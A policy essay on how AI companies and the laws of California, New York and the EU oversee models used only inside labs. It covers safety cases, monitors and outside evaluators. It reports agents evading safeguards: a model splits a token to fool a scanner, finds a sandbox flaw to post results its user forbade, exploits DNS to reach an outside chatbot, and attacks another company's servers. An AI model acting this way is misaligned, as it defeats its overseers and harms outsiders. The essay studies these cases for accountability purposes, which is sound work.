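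OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company confirmed the rating on 1 September. One test used 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During it, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had known about and used them in its attack. In another assessment, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

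OpenAI decided it needed protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It applied the protection against unauthorised actions during internal development as well as at release. The company also encrypted checkpoints and isolated its work on Astra more strictly, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

To test Astra's own behaviour, staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to reach those targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests. This is a large improvement on a test closely modelled on a real failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. Astra may also have left the targets alone because it recognised the trap.

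The rule clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A company that wanted to ignore its framework could have disputed the rating for several more weeks.

But the framework did not contain the safeguard requirements that OpenAI then had to meet. The company had expected to update it before any model became Critical, but instead wrote new requirements while the model was in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023. Two weeks later, the company announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

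Judging whether safeguards are sufficient is much harder when the same people choose both the standard and the safeguards in the same month. OpenAI may well have chosen a good standard, but if it had published one in 2025, outsiders could have used it for comparison.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the Preparedness Framework, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

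This partial coverage includes an agent that evades its monitors, but it seems to leave out an employee who uses an internal model to plan a biological attack. That employee is dangerous whether or not the model evades its monitors.

In other ways, the newer document is broader. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds a category called loss of control, with three tiers:

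- At tier 1, a model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only when researchers set up the situation carefully.
- At tier 2, it works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

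OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and it records why, including what might later make the decision wrong. That last requirement is a good one because it helps staff see when to reconsider an approval. They would need to do so, for example, if OpenAI had approved an agent because its monitors could read the agent's reasoning, and later found that the reasoning had become misleading.

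### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies similar thinking to training itself. It argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because a new model may behave in ways that nobody could predict from the last one.

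According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the team responsible for a training run should write a case explaining how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the sandbox will contain the model, and how monitors will detect trouble. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must answer it.

The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI intends this to count in performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

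The veto and the dissent report are the most promising parts. The veto lets one worried leader force a stop without persuading everyone else, and the dissent report gives that leader an argument that the training team did not write. But all of these people work for the same company and have the same reasons to want the model finished.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and an incident eight days earlier had given it reason to hurry. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that on 20 September an agent in a training run used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours.

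The monitors did well here, and far better than in the summer. The people were slower, and if this was one of the most serious alerts, they took much longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, and published the guidelines during that pause.

The company has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and in September most of the delay came from deciding whether to give it.

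### OpenAI's tests before staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the company's fullest account so far of how a model moves from research to ordinary use by staff. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

A new model runs in isolation during research. Once it is deployed internally and staff can use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, because the sandbox no longer provides most of the protection and the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour.

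Before that move, OpenAI tests alignment and "monitorability", which is how easily a monitor can tell what the model is doing. A model that writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work staff did with Codex to check how the new model behaves in the same situations.

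Replaying real work partly solves a problem that Anthropic had with its 24-hour review, because testers don't have to invent tasks with the variety and untidiness of ordinary engineering. But last month's records won't include the longer and more ambitious jobs that staff may give a stronger model.

OpenAI also gives its internal models the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public. This goes further than Anthropic's practice in August, when a software flag for internal traffic turned off its biological filters. Codex users inside OpenAI must normally use Auto-Review, an automatic check that sends risky actions back to the user. OpenAI says it monitors everything its frontier models produce at this stage.

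The November rules are stronger than OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute a year earlier, which relied almost entirely on the Critical threshold. The rules can require OpenAI to test a model for internal use even if it falls below that threshold. But they still list third-party testing of the most capable models under external deployment, as a step before public release. Staff may therefore use a model widely before anyone outside the company has examined it.

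There is no published pass mark. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, but does not report how often a model may try to get around a restriction before staff lose access to it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, may check such decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divided the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring of real behaviour, and audits in which investigators try to provoke failures. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limits. Those limits make it harder to set a single pass mark, but the company could still publish one for each kind of test.

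### Voluntary rules and the case for flexibility

The strongest case for flexible rules is an earlier failure at OpenAI. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. The model had passed OpenAI's existing tests, and a limited group of staff had begun to use it.

In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post the results only to Slack, but the task's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model tried to follow the public instructions. When its sandbox blocked this, it spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up at this point.

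In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when it ran its program, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

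OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its experience supports this. A company that had promised in 2025 to run a certain list of tests would have missed both of these failures, even if it had run them all as promised. A detailed rule can also make people concentrate on satisfying it. Safeguards also take resources, and a company may need to adjust how much they take as it learns. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

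Companies also cite competition as a reason. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could be less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument at the same time.

Critics object that rules this flexible hardly restrict a company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but complained that OpenAI had committed to little because it did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations under the framework, which OpenAI calls a "living document". OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but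 this does not cover models it never releases.

A company can also change a rule shortly before it first applies. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing the first model that the standard covered. Neither that change nor OpenAI's late rewrite proves bad faith, since companies often discover a rule's flaws only when they have to apply it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule to fix it or to avoid following it.

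A company can resolve much of this disagreement by staying flexible about its tests and committing firmly to how it will respond to the results. OpenAI could not have listed the token trick in advance, but it could have promised to withdraw any model that deliberately broke out of its sandbox during staff use, to have someone outside the team approve its return, and to publish what happened within a month. It did withdraw the model and later described the failures publicly, so such a promise would have added little burden in this case. The promise would matter more if a future model were further ahead of its competitors and harder to give up.

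For now, shared rules of this kind depend on the companies' cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute offered to help companies develop better practices, which might later become formal standards, but said it was not seeking to make any of them mandatory.

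## What does the law require for models used only inside a company?

Laws in California and New York have turned parts of the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties, and they explicitly mention internal use. The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to a model that is never sold. These laws mostly require a company to have a plan, follow it and report on it. None of them requires a regulator's approval before the company's staff start using a new model.

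### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties on internal use fall on "large" developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

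A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also explain in the framework how it protects unreleased model weights from its own people and from outsiders.

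California's *SB 53* requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must do this every three months unless it arranges another reasonable schedule, and the summaries are confidential.

With summaries due every three months, an unreleased model may appear in only a few, or none, before the public learns of it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so a model like that would probably appear in two summaries. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it, so that model might have appeared in none.

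Faster reporting applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the company must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model used it to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

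An attack on another company's servers may therefore not qualify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better rules on sharing information.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the investigation. But Kwon and Casper point out that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices an agent misbehaving may not be covered.

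California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives the frameworks some legal force, though a company that commits to little can easily comply. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

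The amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including the size thresholds, the definition of a critical incident and the summaries every three months. The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law differs from California's in several ways:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The clock starts when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.
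- A large developer must file a statement identifying itself before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. It renews the statement every two years and pays a share of the office's costs.
- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to file the statement costs $1,000 a day.
- The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
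- It has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. This power may matter more than the 72-hour deadline because the legislature left several important terms undefined.

Any frontier developer must report critical incidents, but only large ones can be penalized for failing to do so. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has little revenue could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under this law.

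### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The first major amendment to the Act came into force that month, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. But lawyers were still arguing about unreleased models in the autumn.

The EU AI Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research argues that a company can do this by giving a system to its own staff in Europe. Pistillo also sets out the main objection. The Act treats a model separately from the system built around it, and its rules for general-purpose models start when a company places the model "on the market". A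 model that never leaves the company may not meet that condition.

The Act's preamble partly addresses internal use. A model should count as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a narrower test, under which internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

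An agent that maintains the code of a public chatbot could plausibly meet the Commission's test. An agent that only runs experiments for the next model is a harder case, because the product it is helping build does not exist yet.

Where the Act applies, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to manage these risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

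The Code does not require regular summaries of internal use. A signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report when it places a model on the market, which must describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. It must report serious incidents sooner:

- within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*
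- within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- within 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far more than either American state can impose.

If a company uses a model internally in March and releases it in June, its duties under the Code cover what it did in March. If it instead decides in June not to release the model, it can argue that it never had those duties, even though the risk to its own systems in March was the same.

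### The dispute over the research exemption

One of the Act's two research exemptions covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A good example is a model that researchers train to cheat so that they can study cheating. Kwon and Casper, following Pistillo, think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify, because the research is aimed at a product. No court has tested this reading, and a company could describe much of its work as scientific research.

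The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this as the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption ends when staff start using the model for ordinary work.

The incidents of summer 2026 raised a different problem, because they happened during tests and harmed outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

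An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase but can intervene if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, though the comparison explains why Europeans would want the Act to apply. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and an accident doesn't count as either. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) notes, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials. MLex also reports that lawmakers and legal experts were asking in September whether the Act needs an update.

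The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale, since a company's duty to manage a model's risks covers the model's whole life. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties apply only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the other model, which was mainly responsible for the attack.

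### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

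Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026) lists the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

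Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would not have to claim that an escaped agent had gone into service.

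OpenAI's reporting record shows how much the current rules leave to the company. It notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that it had filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers had revealed the incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

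Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, while The Next Web cites the Commission as saying that OpenAI has. OpenAI may have filed the report after Euractiv's article appeared.

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents without undue delay but is unclear about how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

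### One model under three laws

Suppose a California company with $10 billion in annual sales trains a model called Kestrel using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the EU's Code. From February to April 2027, staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use Kestrel as a coding agent, mainly for research on the next model and sometimes to fix the company's public chatbot. In March, an agent switches off its own monitor and hides this from its user. Nobody gets hurt. The company retires Kestrel in May without releasing it.

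| Question | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law apply? | Yes | Yes, because staff run Kestrel in New York | Probably, because of the Dublin staff and the chatbot work, but the company could dispute it |
| What must the company file before staff start? | Nothing about Kestrel | A statement identifying the company, but not Kestrel | Nothing specific to Kestrel |
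| What regular report must it make? | About one confidential summary | About one confidential summary | None |
| Must it report the March incident? | Within 15 days, if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | No clear deadline, because there was no concrete harm |
| What is the largest fine for a first violation? | $1 million | $1 million | $300 million |

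In this example, the RAISE Act would not have applied if the company had kept Kestrel's development, servers and users out of New York. It also would not have applied, even in New York, if staff had used the model in the autumn of 2026.

Without the Dublin staff, the company would no longer be supplying Kestrel for its own use in the EU. The Commission could still argue that the Act applies because of the work on the chatbot, or under a separate provision that covers cases where people in the EU use a system's output, but both arguments would be harder to win.

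California and New York would probably learn that Kestrel existed, though perhaps only after staff had used it for most of the three months. The EU can impose a much larger fine but might not learn about the model at all. Customers and the public might not hear about it from any of the three, because the states require public reports on individual models only when a company offers a model to others.

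### Three gaps in the laws

In early 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these laws and a proposed federal one, and found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

#### Unclear scope

A company may be able to argue that the rules do not apply to its internal model. Both state laws, for example, require a company's framework to cover how it reviews its safety assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

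This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest, at least in the American states. The word "extensively" limits only the duty to review assessments before that decision. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries have no such limit, so they can apply even to light use by staff. New York's new office could also define the word in its rules. The uncertainty in EU law is more serious because it affects whether a company has any duties for the model.

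#### Assessments that go out of date

Regulators are used to products that stay the same between versions, but an internal model can change every week as engineers train it further, connect it to new tools or make specialised copies. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and changes it daily throughout February. By March the model may have quite different abilities, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure.

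Both state laws let the company decide which changes are large enough to matter. The EU's Code calls for a new assessment after certain events, such as giving a model more tools. This approach suits internal models better than a fixed date does, but the company still judges whether the change has undermined its earlier argument that the model is safe.

#### Dependence on what companies disclose

Customers and independent researchers can examine a released model, and they often notice when something goes wrong. A regulator knows little about an internal model beyond what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

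A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have let officials demand code, training data and weights from developers, but officials would first have had to know which companies had a model worth asking about. New York's registration rule partly solves this problem by identifying the companies, though not their models.

Even when a company reports, both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. This is probably the most important of the three gaps, because a clear definition of "extensive" use would help little if a regulator still had to trust the company's account of how staff used the model.

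### A common format for internal-use reports

A company that operates in all three places might have to describe the same internal model to three regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one format that would satisfy all of them. A company would write a report whenever it gave staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. In the report, the company would describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and argue that the model was safe enough to use.

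The format includes indicators sorted by the type of threat and the factors that make it dangerous. To keep the work manageable, a company could generally report on only its most capable or highest-risk internal model. The guide is mainly for companies' own safety teams, but also for regulators and auditors who want to know what a good report looks like.

Tying the report to a new model would help with the second gap. In the Kestrel example, the company would have to make its case around the beginning of February, when staff could still act on any objections, rather than at some point in the following three months. But the company would still decide which models were "substantially" more capable, and a report in a standard format could still be false. The paper also treats all three sets of rules as requiring reports on internal use, but it is less certain that the EU rules do so for a model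 that never goes on sale.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name does not limit the Accord to models beyond human ability.

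The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An auditor with good access could learn much more about an internal model than California or New York will learn from a summary. But a company that missed the December deadline would face no fine under the Accord, and companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

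## Can outsiders check what happens inside?

Most of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from the companies that own them. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that this is not enough. Gioino reports that Chan also doubted whether the tests companies publish before a release represent how those companies have used the model.

Outsiders have three main ways to check. They can test a model's final checkpoint shortly before release, or assess a whole company at intervals, as METR did with four companies in early 2026. They can also work inside a company as embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as an employee.

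| Kind of check | What outsiders can examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a final checkpoint | What the version about to be released can do and how it behaves | Earlier checkpoints, models with no planned release, and how staff use and monitor them |
| Periodic company assessment | The strongest internal models, and the company's answers about how it uses and monitors them | Changes between assessments, and anything the company does not disclose |
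| Embedded evaluation | Training records, monitoring systems and staff, while work is going on | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Most outside testing has been of the first kind, and it has become harder to do well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. One testing company was asked for a harder hacking test built on unpublished security flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

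### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. More time for testing would not solve this problem.

Apollo, like METR before it, points out that a model can do serious harm before its release, and that many risks depend on the company's practices, which a tester who receives only the model can't see. Apollo adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had explained in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless to a tester and behave differently afterwards.

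The Hugging Face attack fits this argument closely. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, so there would have been no final checkpoint for outsiders to test. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's Mythos 5, because the UK AI Security Institute's test did reveal how reckless that model could be, though such a test can't undo what a model did earlier.

It is less certain that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw agents using the unauthorised message board in May and again in June, and the agents carried on. An outsider might have been more alarmed by the same records, or might have had a narrow assignment and never opened them. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because it is one of the few organisations that could do this work.

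### What METR agreed to in early 2026

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR accepted terms that gave the four companies a lot of influence but no veto. It sent them a draft a week before publication, told them it was not asking for approval, and made minor edits after hearing their comments. Some of its earlier agreements required a company's approval before METR could publish.

A company could leave the project silently at any time until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether another company joined and then left.

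The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR said it depends on good working relationships with the companies, which made it slower to contest redactions and careful not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

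Careful investigators drop claims they can't defend, but METR does not say whether it was as strict with weak claims that favored a company as with those that criticized one. If it wasn't, the report will be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence is. The lack of comparisons between companies is a more definite loss, because METR found that their monitors varied in quality and readers can't tell which companies had bad ones.

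METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public. One reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true, although the companies did agree to a report they could not block.

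### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt, under contract to METR, went to OpenAI's offices with METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first message boards, in May, and the week after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network.

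The team had seven set questions. Some covered basic facts, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The rest covered what the agents did and in what order, whether they collaborated, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. The team could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded.

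The team also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments like Anthropic's, in which the company restarted its models partway through their recorded attacks. METR and Redwood could describe what OpenAI's agents did but not test what they would have done in slightly different conditions.

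The evidence improved during the investigation. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, ending on 31 July. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board for other purposes.

After the team pointed out gaps in its early drafts, OpenAI invited it back for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August. On the last visit, the team received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To check whether these were enough, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It concluded that they covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

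OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The team says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. In response to other feedback from OpenAI, the team made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

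### Was that investigation independent?

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the questions, could redact the answers, and could decline to invite the same people next time. One critic wanted outside investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's permission.

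Some critics also complained that the team could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The report shows that the agreed period was longer, but the critics were nearly right in practice because the team had almost no transcripts from before 7 July.

The outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They still stand by their conclusions. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and consider the investigation an excellent precedent.

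The report is good evidence of what the agents did, although the critics are right about the terms. It gives a detailed and unflattering account of about 700 agents attacking another company. The team pushed for better data and got it, and it disclosed the weaknesses of its methods.

The report is very little help in judging OpenAI's staff. For example, on 27 June the on-call responders advised letting the ExploitGym run continue. This was within the agreed dates, but none of the set questions covered it.

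### Access "like an employee's"

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies promised to let outsiders see much more. Companies had already tried this on a smaller scale. According to Wiblin, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and was told to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment. An Anthropic staff member had suggested the exercise.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, sets out what a fuller version might include. It recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, which permissions and security controls apply to them, and how well aligned the models are. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)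 welcomed the companies' promise but warned that it might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their assignments differ considerably, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger behind thezvi, sets out:

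| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitors as well | METR chooses its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
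| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected alignment tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to give them more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

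Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The pilot agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to study. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that a model its staff ordinarily use can reach the company's Slack, so the model may be able to read conversations that its assessors can't.

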